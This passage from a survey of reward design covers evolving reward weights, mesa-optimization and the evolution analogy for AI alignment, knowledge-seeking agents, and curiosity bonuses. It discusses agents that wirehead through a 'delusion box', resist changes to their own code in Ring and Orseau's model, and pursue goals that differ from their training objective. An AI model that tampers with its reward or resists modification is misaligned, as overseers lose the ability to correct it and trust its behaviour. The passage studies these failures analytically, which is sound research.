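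Agents born with a weaker taste for berries would leave more descendants, so selection would weaken that taste across the population if the population lasted long enough. The bushes might then recover, and the best reward would change again. Whether a population survives depends on how fast its rewards can change compared with how fast its world changes.

### Mothers that adjust their children's rewards

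Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tested a faster kind of correction, in which a mother's experience changes the rewards her children inherit. The simulated animals, called Ents, live for up to 200 seconds in a small world of edible plants. They share one policy, which can keep learning from all their experience.

An Ent's reward is a weighted sum of seven things: food eaten, offspring, pain, and changes in four kinds of possession, one of which is coins. The weights start at 1 for offspring and 0.3 each for food and coins. The weight for pain, which includes dying early, stays fixed. The others change as follows:

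1. An Ent inherits its mother's weights and a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by each age.
2. During its life, it adds up the reward of each kind that it actually collects.
3. When it gives birth, it compares each total with the expected one. If it has collected more than expected, it raises that weight and that expectation by a fixed step. If it has collected less, it lowers them.
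4. The child inherits the adjusted weights and expectations.

For example, a mother might have expected a total of 12 from coins by her age but collected only 9. If the step were 0.01, her child's coin weight would be 0.29 instead of 0.30.

Under this rule, a mother who happens to collect many coins passes on a stronger liking for them, even if coins are harming the population. Differences in birth rates correct this. Ents that spend their time on coins eat less and have fewer children, so more of the adjustments come from mothers who collected few coins. Bailey compares the result to a majority vote. Because children inherit the effects of their mother's experience, the process is closer to upbringing than to genetics.

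Coins have no use in this world, and collecting them takes time and energy. A constant supply of up to 30 coins every ten seconds did not affect populations, but every population died out at 50 or more. Bailey then raised the supply steadily from 10 to either 107 or 150 over 10,000 seconds, and varied what could change in response. "Genes" in the table means inherited bodily traits, such as size and lifespan, but not reward weights.

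| What could change | Populations surviving the slower rise | Populations surviving the faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Genes | 0% | 0% |
| Policy | 0% | 0% |
| Policy and genes | 0% | 0% |
| Policy and rewards | 80% | 83% |
| Policy, rewards and genes | 75% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 10 or 12 populations. In control runs where the supply stayed at 10, every population survived.

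Learning alone delayed extinction but didn't prevent it. In the slower rise, populations that could learn lasted 9,970 seconds on average, compared with 6,192 for those that couldn't. Collecting fewer coins and living longer would have earned more total reward, but the Ents died out before they learned to do this. In a typical run without learning, the population looked stable for about 6,000 seconds and then crashed with little warning, because each death left more coins for the survivors to chase.

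Where rewards could change, the average coin weight in the surviving populations fell from 0.3 to between 0.03 and 0.04. The weights for food and offspring stayed close to their starting values. Ents still picked up nearby coins, but they had largely abandoned the coin-seeking that their ancestors' reward function encouraged and no longer neglected food or mates for it.

When genes could change as well, the Ents died out if the supply rose quickly. Bailey suggests that random variation in their bodies did more harm than good under stress, and that the population collapsed before its rewards could adjust. When the supply rose slowly, the Ents' bodies evolved to suit their old habit of collecting nearly all the coins. They became smaller and shorter-lived, and their numbers grew so much that together they could again collect that many without dying out.

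In another experiment, picking up a coin directly changed an Ent's energy and its chance of reproducing. When coins were beneficial, the coin weight rose to its maximum of 1, in about 4,000 seconds for a strong benefit and 8,000 for a weak one. When coins were mildly poisonous and their supply rose slowly, the weight fell to about 0.01 and 75% of populations survived. No populations survived when the poison was stronger and the supply rose faster. Because both the dose and the speed differed, this comparison can't show which was decisive.

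Bailey also tried starting the coin weight at almost zero, in a population that had never seen a coin. The weight stayed there when coins were useless, but rose to 1 within about 15,000 seconds when they were beneficial. A motivation can therefore grow from almost nothing if the designer has already included a term for it in the reward function. Bailey proposes adding new terms when agents encounter something surprising, but has not built a system that does so.

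The controls show that a fixed reward was the problem. But because Bailey, unlike Kanagawa and Doya, never let the weights mutate at random, they don't show that relying on a mother's experience works better than chance. Random mutation and selection might also have saved some populations, though perhaps more slowly.

### A reward for copies of one's genes

João Abrantes and two colleagues tried to avoid the gap altogether. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, they define a fixed reward that is meant to stay aligned with fitness however the world changes. At each step, agent *i* receives

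$$r^i_t = \sum_{j\ \text{alive}} k(g^i, g^j)$$

where *k* is the share of genes that agents *i* and *j* have in common. An agent counts itself as 1. If it has two living children, each with half its genes, and no other relatives, its reward is 2 per step. If one child dies, the reward falls to 1.5. At its own death, the agent receives a final reward for all the copies of its genes that will exist afterwards, with later ones counting for less. It therefore benefits from leaving its family well placed.

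This works only under strong assumptions:

- Something outside the agents must read everyone's genes and hand out the reward. Abrantes and colleagues accept that this is possible only in a simulation.
- The agent must receive credit for events after its death. The method estimates this credit from the returns that surviving relatives can expect.
- Later copies must count for less, or the final reward could be infinite. The reward therefore gives little weight to distant descendants.
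- Someone must decide what counts as a gene. In the experiments, genes were labels that identified relatives and had no effect on behaviour.

A reward that is aligned with fitness can also be hard to learn from. Singh and colleagues' simulated bird ate hardly any worms when its reward depended only on the worms it ate. Abrantes and colleagues claim that their reward is always aligned with fitness, but not that it is the best reward for a given learner. Agents probably learn more from it than from a reward for births alone, because they receive it at every step.

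In one experiment, agents in a grid world gathered food, attacked one another and reproduced. At first they learned to attack everyone. As they became better at finding food, their families grew and relatives attacked each other more. The agents then learned to spare their relatives, and eventually old, infertile agents let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food. The reward formula stayed the same throughout, so agents' behavior can change greatly under a stable reward.

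Agents trained this way also drove out families trained with a standard evolutionary algorithm when the two kinds shared a world. But the only changes the agents faced during training came from one another. The food and terrain followed the same rules throughout, and nobody tested the agents under different rules.

### Reward programs that displace one another

Researchers at Google DeepMind built *Habitats*, a system with a population of reward functions, each written as a program and paired with a policy trained on it. A program survives or disappears according to how well the policies perform, not whether it runs out of energy.

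At each generation, the system scores every policy under every reward program. Let *F*[*k*, *i*] be the score of policy *k* under reward *i*. Reward *i* survives only if

$$F[i,i] = \max_k F[k,i] \quad\text{and}\quad F[i,i] > F[\text{random},i]$$

A reward remains in the population only if the policy trained on it scores at least as well under that reward as any other policy, and better than random actions. Suppose the policy trained to sort cards scores 7 under the sorting reward, while a policy trained on an arithmetic puzzle scores 8 under the same reward. The sorting reward then disappears. The population can still sort cards, but sorting is no longer one of its objectives.

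Something like this happened in a world where agents moved cards between a hand and three places on a table. In one of three runs, a policy trained to make arithmetic patterns eliminated four simpler objectives, including putting cards in ascending order. The population narrowed for a while, then diversified again with objectives that combined order, odd and even numbers, primes and divisibility. Another run had a broad mix of objectives throughout, although individual ones kept replacing each other. Simulated bodies acquired objectives such as crawling, jumping on the spot and running backwards.

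Under this rule, an objective persists if it is learnable and no other policy does better at it, regardless of whether pursuing it would keep an agent alive. The physical world stays the same throughout, and only the competition changes.

In Habitats, a language model produces the new objectives, so they emerge differently than in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, where mutation changed numbers at random and births and deaths selected among them. The model is given one prompt to plan which rewards to combine or change, using a report on how varied the population is, and another to write the code. The prompts specify a "simple and interesting" objective, so human ideas about what is interesting influence the objectives before any selection takes place.

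The prompts also give examples. The one for the simulated cheetah suggests running backwards, which the paper presents as its clearest discovery. Other objectives, such as crawling with a low, flat body, were not among the examples. The diversity score also depended on the model, and was 62% higher with Gemini 4 Argon than with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Selection determined which proposals lasted, but much of their content came from a model trained on human writing.

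### Human evolution as a warning about AI

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have drawn a lesson from the gap between reward and fitness in humans. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) sets out the argument in detail.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The algorithm that trains a neural network is an optimizer, because it searches for network settings that score well. The trained network may sometimes be an optimizer too, in which case they call it a mesa-optimizer. Its objective only has to produce good results in training, so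 it can differ from the training algorithm's objective.

For example, suppose an agent learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. Training rewards it for reaching doors, but an agent that seeks red things would do equally well. The difference appears only in a maze with a blue door and some red objects, where the agent that seeks red things would navigate skillfully to a red object instead of the door.

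In the analogy, evolution is the training algorithm and human brains are the mesa-optimizers. Roughly speaking, evolution selected people for spreading their genes. Yet few people care how common their genes are, and some choose not to have children. A trained AI system might likewise come to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, proof that such a mismatch is possible. They don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny, and they base their case on other arguments.

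### Objections to the analogy

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counters that humans are an evolutionary success, since they are more than 10,000 times as numerous as a typical great ape species. Contraception has existed for thousands of years without stopping population growth. If intelligence usually led a species to abandon reproduction, one might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations that died out that way.

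Commenters on the essay object that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whatever happens to the total. A gene can spread because its carriers have slightly more offspring than their neighbours, even if every copy reduces the fertility of the whole species. Such a gene could spread through the whole population and then drive it extinct. People who choose to have fewer children than they could are doing badly by this relative measure.

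The size of the human population is good evidence that human motivations have not been disastrous for reproduction so far. It is weaker evidence that people share evolution's supposed goal, because different goals can lead to the same result for a long time. Bailey's Ents also looked stable until shortly before they collapsed.

A more serious objection, from Pope (2023) in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, is that evolution and AI training work too differently for the comparison to be useful. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted leap in AI abilities that alignment methods fail to keep up with.) Evolution adjusts a genome, which builds a brain, which learns for a lifetime. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. What the brain learned is lost at death, except for what culture passes on.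 AI developers, by contrast, usually directly train the network they will use.

Pope adds that modern people learn from birth in the modern world, rather than being trained in one world and then used in another. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore separate training runs of a similar system on different data, and it isn't surprising that they turn out differently.

This is a strong objection to treating humans as an example of the red-door problem, but the human case still suggests that a reward can stop serving its purpose while the learner is in training, which is a reason to choose rewards carefully. The human case is closer to that of Bailey's Ents than to the maze. The Ents kept learning as their world changed, but they still died out when their reward stayed fixed.

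Some evolved agents come closer to the red-door case. Hamon and colleagues' agents inherited their behaviour rather than learning it from reward. Nine of them still left food uneaten in test worlds where it no longer grew back, even though the behaviour was useless there. But nobody has shown that these agents were searching for ways to reach an objective, so they are not clear examples of mesa-optimizers.

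*the evolution argument sucks*, a 2026 essay, argues that a genome can't easily ensure that every adult, in any environment, will want something as abstract as spreading their genes. It considers this failure weak evidence about training, because training sets the connections of a particular network. The essay accepts that a selection process can produce goals that differ from its criterion, but argues that direct evidence about AI systems is now far better than any analogy. That seems right, since the human case shows that a mismatch is possible but gives little idea of how likely one is in a trained network.

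Some critics go further and expect training to produce the intended goal. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the character Simplicia objects that people successfully train deep learning systems for very specific tasks all the time. This success is good evidence that training produces the intended behaviour in familiar conditions. But if every door in training is red, an agent that seeks red things also reaches the doors, so only a test with doors of another colour would distinguish it from an agent that seeks doors.

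## What a perfect maximiser of each intrinsic reward would do

When a curious agent gets stuck, the cause may be its reward or its learning. Mantiuk and colleagues' image-based agent, for example, went back and forth between familiar places because its representation of them kept shifting. A better learner with the same reward might have moved on. Theorists separate the two causes by imagining an agent with unlimited computation that always finds the policy with the highest expected reward, so any remaining failure comes from the reward.

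The usual starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a maximally intelligent reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, and plans for all of them at once. No computer can run AIXI or its relatives exactly, and *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter) describes them as models of rational behaviour rather than practical algorithms. For curious versions with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that a program could eventually settle on nearly optimal choices, although nobody could tell when it had done so.

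### Knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, removed the external reward from this kind of agent and gave it the aim of exploring its world as well as possible. The agent has a set of possible worlds and a weight $w_\nu$ for each, which is its probability that world ν is the actual one. Its forecast for an observation *e* averages over the worlds:

$$\xi(e) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e)$$

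Here ν(*e*) is the probability of *e* in world ν. After each observation, the agent raises the weights of the worlds that predicted it well and lowers the others.

One version of the agent receives $-\log_2 \xi(e)$, a reward for surprise. This works if every possible world is deterministic. Each world then produces exactly one observation after each action, so the agent can be unsure what it will see only if the worlds it still considers possible would produce different observations, and looking will rule some of them out. If worlds can contain randomness, the agent may also be unsure because of noise that all these worlds share. It is rewarded for surprise in both cases, and Leike and Hutter note that it gets distracted by noise.

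Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, rewarded information gain instead. The reward is the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which world is actual:

$$r = H(w) - H(w \mid e)$$

Suppose an agent can either open a drawer or watch television. The drawer holds a red or a blue ball with equal probability, and the television shows one of 16 pictures at random. Opening the drawer gives 1 bit of surprise the first time and none afterwards. The television gives 4 bits every time, so the surprise-seeker watches it for ever. The information-seeker gets 1 bit from the drawer. It gets nothing from the television, because it already knows the pictures are random and no picture changes its beliefs about the world.

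Orseau and colleagues also showed that the information-seeker learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. AIXI does not in general learn this, because it stops exploring once further exploration no longer seems worth the lost reward. The information-seeker avoids traps it could never leave, since a trapped agent learns nothing more, but it can do this only if it has some reason to expect the trap.

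The total reward it can expect is limited by its initial uncertainty, so an agent that starts with 10 bits of uncertainty can expect at most 10 bits of reward. In a small world, the motivation therefore runs out. If the set of possible worlds is rich enough, it may never run out completely, because no finite experience can rule out, for example, that a lamp will fail on some distant date.

### The delusion box

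An agent with real power over its surroundings might also tamper with its own senses. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. At every step, the agent can give the box a program that turns the true observation into any other. The box initially passes observations through unchanged.

They considered four agents that plan in the same way but value different things:

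| Agent | What it values | Constant use of the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward signal in its observations | Yes, to set the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that count as success, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to show itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeker | Ruling out possible worlds | No |

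For the reinforcement learner, the argument is a short calculation. Let *P* be the agent's probability that it has a delusion box, and let $\bar r$, between 0 and 1, be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because the box can supply a reward of 1. Ignoring it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box once

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

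An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 starts to use the box when *P* exceeds two-thirds, while one that expects 0.9 starts only when *P* exceeds about 91%.

The prediction-seeker would use the box to create its own version of Schmidhuber's dark room, where every observation is easy to predict. The knowledge-seeker gains nothing this way. If it programs the box to show flashing lights, it learns nothing about the world outside, because it would see the same lights in every possible world with such a box. To rule out more worlds, it has to let the true observations through.

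Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. Under simple assumptions, the best reinforcement learner behaves like an agent that values only survival. It can get the maximum reward from the box as long as its code stays intact, so the world matters to it only as a source of danger. The prediction-seeker has a harder choice, because it must replace its observations to make them predictable, which stops it from seeing threats. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, but it continues to investigate the world, a little more cautiously.

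This result is encouraging for the stability of curiosity. The knowledge-seeker values future histories by its present standard, even those in which its code has changed. A less curious successor would learn less, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but this goes well beyond their evidence. An agent that resists fooling itself could still harm people while investigating them, and nothing in its reward would prevent this.

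The result also has technical limits. Most of the steps are informal arguments, and the one about the knowledge-seeker covers an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to eventually behave the same way. They also assume deterministic worlds, and their knowledge-seeker tries to make its history as improbable as possible, which is a form of surprise-seeking. If the box contained a source of random numbers, that agent could use it to feed itself random observations. An agent rewarded for information gain should have no reason to do this, since it would know that the numbers were random.

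The box also changes only what the agent observes and can't directly alter its beliefs or its record of past reward. A practical system keeps both in ordinary computer memory. If it learns by repeating whatever raised its recorded reward, it could learn to change the record.

As a remedy for agents with other goals, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* suggests defining what they value in terms of their model of the world rather than their raw observations. An agent that wants food in the cupboard then gains nothing from a fake picture of food. This requires an accurate model, but the article argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

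### Comparing histories

An agent can keep its senses accurate and still not look at the most informative parts of its world. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) propose a test of exploration that doesn't depend on any reward. The test is whether the history an agent collects under one policy could stand in for the history it would have collected under another.

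To compare policy A with policy B:

1. Run A in one of the possible worlds for as long as necessary, and record its actions and observations.
2. Give this history to a converter, a rule that may use random numbers but isn't told which world the history came from.
3. The converter produces a history of the kind that B would have collected in the same world, starting from the beginning.
4. A explores at least as well as B if converters can match the probabilities of B's histories as closely as anyone likes. This must hold in every possible world and for every finite length of history.

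A strictly dominates B if A passes this test against B but B fails it against A. For example, an agent that opened two drawers can produce the record of an agent that opened only the first by deleting a line from its own. The agent that opened only the first drawer can't produce the other's record if it doesn't know what the second drawer contains.

The error in the comparison is

$$\delta(A,B) = \inf_{G}\; \sup_{Q}\; d\big(G(A_Q),\, B_Q\big)$$

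Here $A_Q$ and $B_Q$ are the distributions of histories in world *Q*, *G* is the converter, and *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The formula gives the best converter's error in the world where it does worst. If someone must use a history to choose between options with payoffs from 0 to 1, using the converted history lowers their payoff by at most δ on average.

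### The alarm machine

Viteri and colleagues apply the test to a machine whose alarm may go off a single time, at a moment the agent doesn't know in advance, or may stay silent for ever. When the machine starts, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes:

- In inspect mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns its display off.
- In play mode, the machine doesn't reveal this, but its display stays on. Pressing a button chooses the digit on the display, and a fair coin flip chooses its colour.

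After startup, the agent alternates between observing the display and observing whether the alarm is ringing. It can hear the alarm in both modes.

Inspecting strictly dominates playing. A converter with an inspector's history can produce a player's history without a working display by choosing button presses as a player would, flipping coins for the colours, and copying the alarm observations. But a converter with a player's history can't reproduce the startup answer. After a thousand silent checks, the history is the same whether the alarm will never ring or will ring on the next check, so however the converter answers, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of these worlds. More silence doesn't help, because the alarm could still ring later.

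Three common kinds of reward nevertheless favour playing:

| Reward | If the agent inspects | If the agent plays |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, total over 64 steps | At most about 16 | About 23 or more |
| Surprise, each time it observes the display | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Empowerment, each time it is about to observe the display | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The count bonus is $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ for an observation the agent has already made *N* times. The machine has only four possible observations, numbered 0 to 3. With the display off, almost everything the inspector observes is a 0, so its bonus shrinks quickly. A player can slow this decline by spreading its observations over more of the numbers. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises total reward over 64 or more steps skips the inspection.

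The surprise reward is high when the agent observes something it forecast with low probability. At startup, inspecting reveals the answer together with a random colour, and playing shows one of the four numbers at random. Each gives 2 bits, so the answer earns no more reward than noise. After that, an agent that plays gets another bit from the coin flips each time it looks at the active display. The surprise-seeker therefore skips the inspection at every discount factor between 0 and 1.

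Empowerment, the agent's potential influence on what it will observe, is greater with the active display because the agent can choose the digit. The inspector knows exactly how the buttons would have worked, but empowerment rewards only having control. Unlike Mantiuk and colleagues' agent, which looked only one step ahead, this agent would gain nothing from a longer horizon. The result holds for action sequences of any fixed length.

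Three other rewards each fail in a different small world where one action would reveal an unknown fact about how that world works. An agent rewarded for unpredictable actions and outcomes takes that action only a third of the time. An agent rewarded for spreading its time evenly over states never takes it. Under DIAYN, which rewards skills that an observer can tell apart, the best sets of skills take it at most half the time.

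### How rewards for information can fail

An agent rewarded for information gain inspects the alarm machine at every discount factor between 0 and 1, and over every finite lifetime. But if it lives forever and adds up its reward without discounting, it has no preference between the modes.

In the example, the agent gives a probability of one half to an alarm that never rings, and each further delay is half as likely as the one before. This amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. An inspector gets 1 bit at once and expects 1 more from waiting to hear when the alarm rings. A player gets its information only by listening, but its total also approaches 2 bits. After *k* silent checks, the player's probability that the alarm will still ring is

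$$\frac{1}{2^k + 1}$$

After ten checks, this is about 0.1%. The player's average uncertainty goes to zero, so having inspected gives no advantage in the infinite total.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the standard. A player that trusts its initial probabilities has lost almost nothing in the long run, but it has still lost something by Viteri and colleagues' test, which must hold in every possible world, including those where the alarm rings after an enormous delay.

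Other rewards for learning depend on the path that the agent's beliefs take. Suppose there are four unknown bits, each a fair coin flip. One option reveals all four together. The other reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The table shows total rewards under four rules, each of which pays the agent for changing its probabilities for the 16 possible worlds:

| Reward for each change in beliefs | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
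|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of squared changes in square roots (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The last two rules can give more reward for learning less. Under the absolute rule, learning one bit halves the number of possible worlds and moves half the probability from the discarded worlds to the others, for a reward of 1. Three such steps give a total reward of 3, but identifying the true world in a single step never gives more than 2, however much it reveals.

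Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this problem because the expected reward for each step equals the expected change in a single score for the agent's beliefs. Adding up these changes cancels the intermediate scores, so the total expected reward depends only on how much the agent knows at the end.

Viteri and colleagues prove that this is enough if there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, the agent gives every world a nonzero initial probability, and it adds up its rewards without a discount. Under these conditions, a policy that explores strictly better than another always earns a higher total reward. If any policies can reproduce the histories of all the others, only those policies earn the maximum.

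The number of worlds matters because the reward measures average knowledge, while the test depends on the worst world. With 16 equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.001 allows an error of at most 0.016 in any one of them. The alarm machine has infinitely many worlds, some with initial probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, so the error in one of these can be large even when the average error is tiny.

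The discount makes early information more valuable. Suppose an agent must choose between learning 1 bit now and 2 bits ten steps later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later bits are worth only about 0.7 of a bit now, so the agent takes the single bit. Using no discount would be strange for an agent that also had a task with a deadline, but it is natural for an agent whose only purpose is to find out as much as possible.

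It is less clear what a perfect maximiser of Schmidhuber's compression progress would do. Viteri and colleagues give an example in which one of the policies with the highest total compression progress explores poorly. They fix the compressor's language before choosing the set of possible worlds, and leave open what happens if the compressor is given that set.

They also construct their own reward, which starts at 1 and subtracts a weighted sum of the errors in reproducing a long list of other histories. It favours every strict improvement in exploration in any set of worlds, but no general algorithm can compute it. They tried finite versions on 22 small sets of worlds. The version that minimised average error did better than the Brier reward in 18, tied in 2 and did worse in 2. This is weak evidence, because they designed the comparison after looking at the cases, and an earlier test with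 criteria set in advance produced no wins over the Brier reward.

### Optimal policies and learning agents

These theorems describe policies that already maximise their reward, but a real agent has to find such a policy by trial and error. During training, it may try both modes of the alarm machine many times, so its training data would contain the startup answer even if its final policy always skips the inspection. An agent can therefore gather useful experience while learning from a reward whose optimum is bad. It may also never get near a good optimum, in which case the reward can be useless in practice.

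The alarm machine is also an unusually harsh environment, because the agent chooses once and can never go back. Most agents in research train in episodes that return them to the start. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a reward always leads to good exploration, but a designer can't use it to estimate how often the reward will fail in games or on robots.

Even a perfect explorer cannot always learn everything about its world. Viteri and colleagues describe a world with two unknown bits in which the first action reveals whichever bit the agent chooses and nothing afterwards reveals the other. The agent cannot learn both under any policy, so a reward can only determine which one it learns.

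### Agents that choose their own goals

In all these cases, someone chose a reward function and the agent kept it for life. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes an agent that repeatedly chooses its own reward function. Each reward function gives 1 for reaching a particular goal state and 0 otherwise. A higher-level rule, the subjective function, chooses the goal based on the agent's own condition.

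His main candidate for that rule is expected prediction error. The error here concerns reward, not what the agent senses. It is positive when things turn out better than the agent's value function predicted. If the agent adds up all the errors it expects on the way to goal *g*, with the usual discount, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

Here $V_g(s)$ is the return the agent would really get from pursuing the goal, and $\hat V_g(s)$ is its current estimate. Some invented numbers show how the rule works:

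| Goal | Real return | Estimated return | Attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Impossible, and known to be | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Within reach, but not yet learned | 0.7 | 0.2 | +0.5 |
| Harder than it looks | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The agent chooses the third goal. As it learns to reach that goal, its estimate rises to 0.7 and the goal stops attracting it, which Gershman calls quenching. An agent that maximised only value would keep returning to the easiest goal. The idea resembles competence progress, but the sign matters more, because this agent avoids goals likely to turn out worse than it expects.

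Gershman cites experiments in which adults and four-year-olds preferred tasks on which they were improving. In another experiment, children asked to fetch a pencil usually took one within easy reach, while children asked to play preferred one they had to jump for. These findings fit his rule, but they are also consistent with learning progress. He has not yet turned the proposal into a complete algorithm.

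The rule also gives a perfect reasoner no reason to prefer any goal. To choose a goal, the agent must expect it to turn out better than its current estimate. But an agent that expects this should raise the estimate immediately, which reduces the expected surprise to zero. Gershman avoids this problem by assuming that the estimate stays frozen, or changes slowly, while the agent calculates the errors. The motivation therefore depends on the agent's value function lagging behind what the agent could infer.

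Gershman considers whether an agent could cheat by choosing rewards that are always available. This would fail because the agent would soon learn to expect reward in every state, and its prediction errors would disappear. He argues that slowing down its own learning would also backfire, because the agent would get less real value. This second argument is weaker, because an agent that could keep its expectations low without losing skill would get positive prediction errors from the same goal indefinitely.

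So the agent's goals are unstable by design, since it drops each one after mastering it. The rule that selects them stays fixed, and in that sense the agent's motivation lasts while its object changes, as with the rats that kept moving on to more complex runways. The motivation stays strong only as long as there are goals the agent can still learn to reach. Gershman also considers a mixed rule that gives some weight to value itself. An agent following this rule would settle on whichever goal was easiest to repeat once it had learned everything within reach.

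## Curiosity bonuses in deep networks and why they fade or get stuck

Agents that learn from images can't measure novelty by simple counting. In a grid world, a bonus of 1/√*N* for a state visited *N* times is easy to compute, because the agent keeps returning to the same cells. On a video-game screen, a single moving object makes almost every image new, so nearly every count is zero. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers proposed three bonuses that work on images.

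### Pseudo-counts

In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) replaced counting with a density model, which learns how probable each screen is. Training the model on a screen raises the probability it assigns to that screen. Relative to the starting probability, the increase is large for a rare screen and small for a familiar one.

Let ρ be the screen's probability before the model trains on it and ρ′ its probability afterwards. Bellemare and colleagues ask what count $\hat N$, out of a total $\hat n$, would produce the same change if the model were simply counting:

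$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n} \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2, as if the agent had seen the screen twice in 100 frames. A screen the agent has never seen can also have a high pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones. The bonus is

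$$r = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}}$$

so an entirely new screen earns 0.5 and a screen with a pseudo-count of 1 earns about 0.05.

One test of the pseudo-count used Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken alternated between 250,000 frames of waiting and 250,000 frames of walking. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the true number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time.

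### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, returned to Schmidhuber's prediction error but changed what the agent predicts. They illustrate the noise problem with an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. If the agent were rewarded for its error in predicting pixels, it would watch the leaves indefinitely, even though they have no effect on it.

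Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each screen *s* into a list of features, φ(*s*).
2. An inverse model guesses the agent's action from the features of two successive screens. Its mistakes train the encoder.
3. A forward model predicts the next features from the current features and the action.
4. The agent's reward is the forward model's error:

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

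where η sets the scale. The leaves don't help the inverse model guess the action, so the encoder has no reason to represent them, and their movement earns no reward.

The inverse model also prevents a trivial solution. An encoder trained only to reduce the forward model's error could give every screen the same features. The forward model's predictions would then always be correct, and the agent would get no curiosity bonus. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) uses inverse dynamics only to keep a learned world model's features from collapsing in this way.

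Pathak and colleagues want the features to include things that the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. Guessing the agent's actions doesn't obviously require information about the car, so the features may leave it out.

With curiosity as its only reward, an agent crossed a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It then explored later levels faster than an agent starting from scratch.

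### Random Network Distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, made the prediction problem itself arbitrary. A target network *f*, whose weights are random and never change, turns each screen *x* into a list of numbers. A second network $\hat f$ learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent sees. The reward is its error:

$$r = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

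The numbers are arbitrary, but a network usually makes smaller errors on inputs like those it has trained on, so the error measures novelty. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in what the network must predict, a model that is too simple or lacks information, and failures of training. Only the first is a reason to explore. Random Network Distillation (RND) removes the second and third, because the target network always gives the same output for a given screen and the predictor can represent it. The agent also doesn't have to predict what happens next, so a coin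 toss adds no error once both outcomes are familiar.

RND agents can count the novelty they expect to find after "game over". Burda and colleagues compare this to a player, Alice, who attempts a risky jump to reach a secret room. If novelty stopped counting when the game ended, she would treat losing as the end of all discovery and be too cautious. In fact, she would lose only the time it takes to play back to the same point. Points earned after "game over" still don't count, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat. The agent therefore learns one value function for points and another for novelty, and adds them.

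### Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers tested pseudo-counts and RND on Atari games, especially Montezuma's Revenge. Its first level is an underground pyramid of 24 rooms, which the player explores while avoiding skulls and traps. Getting from one reward to the next may take hundreds of steps.

| Agent or player | Score | Rooms found |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts, best run | 6,600 | 15 |
| Standard learner (PPO), no bonus | 2,497 | |
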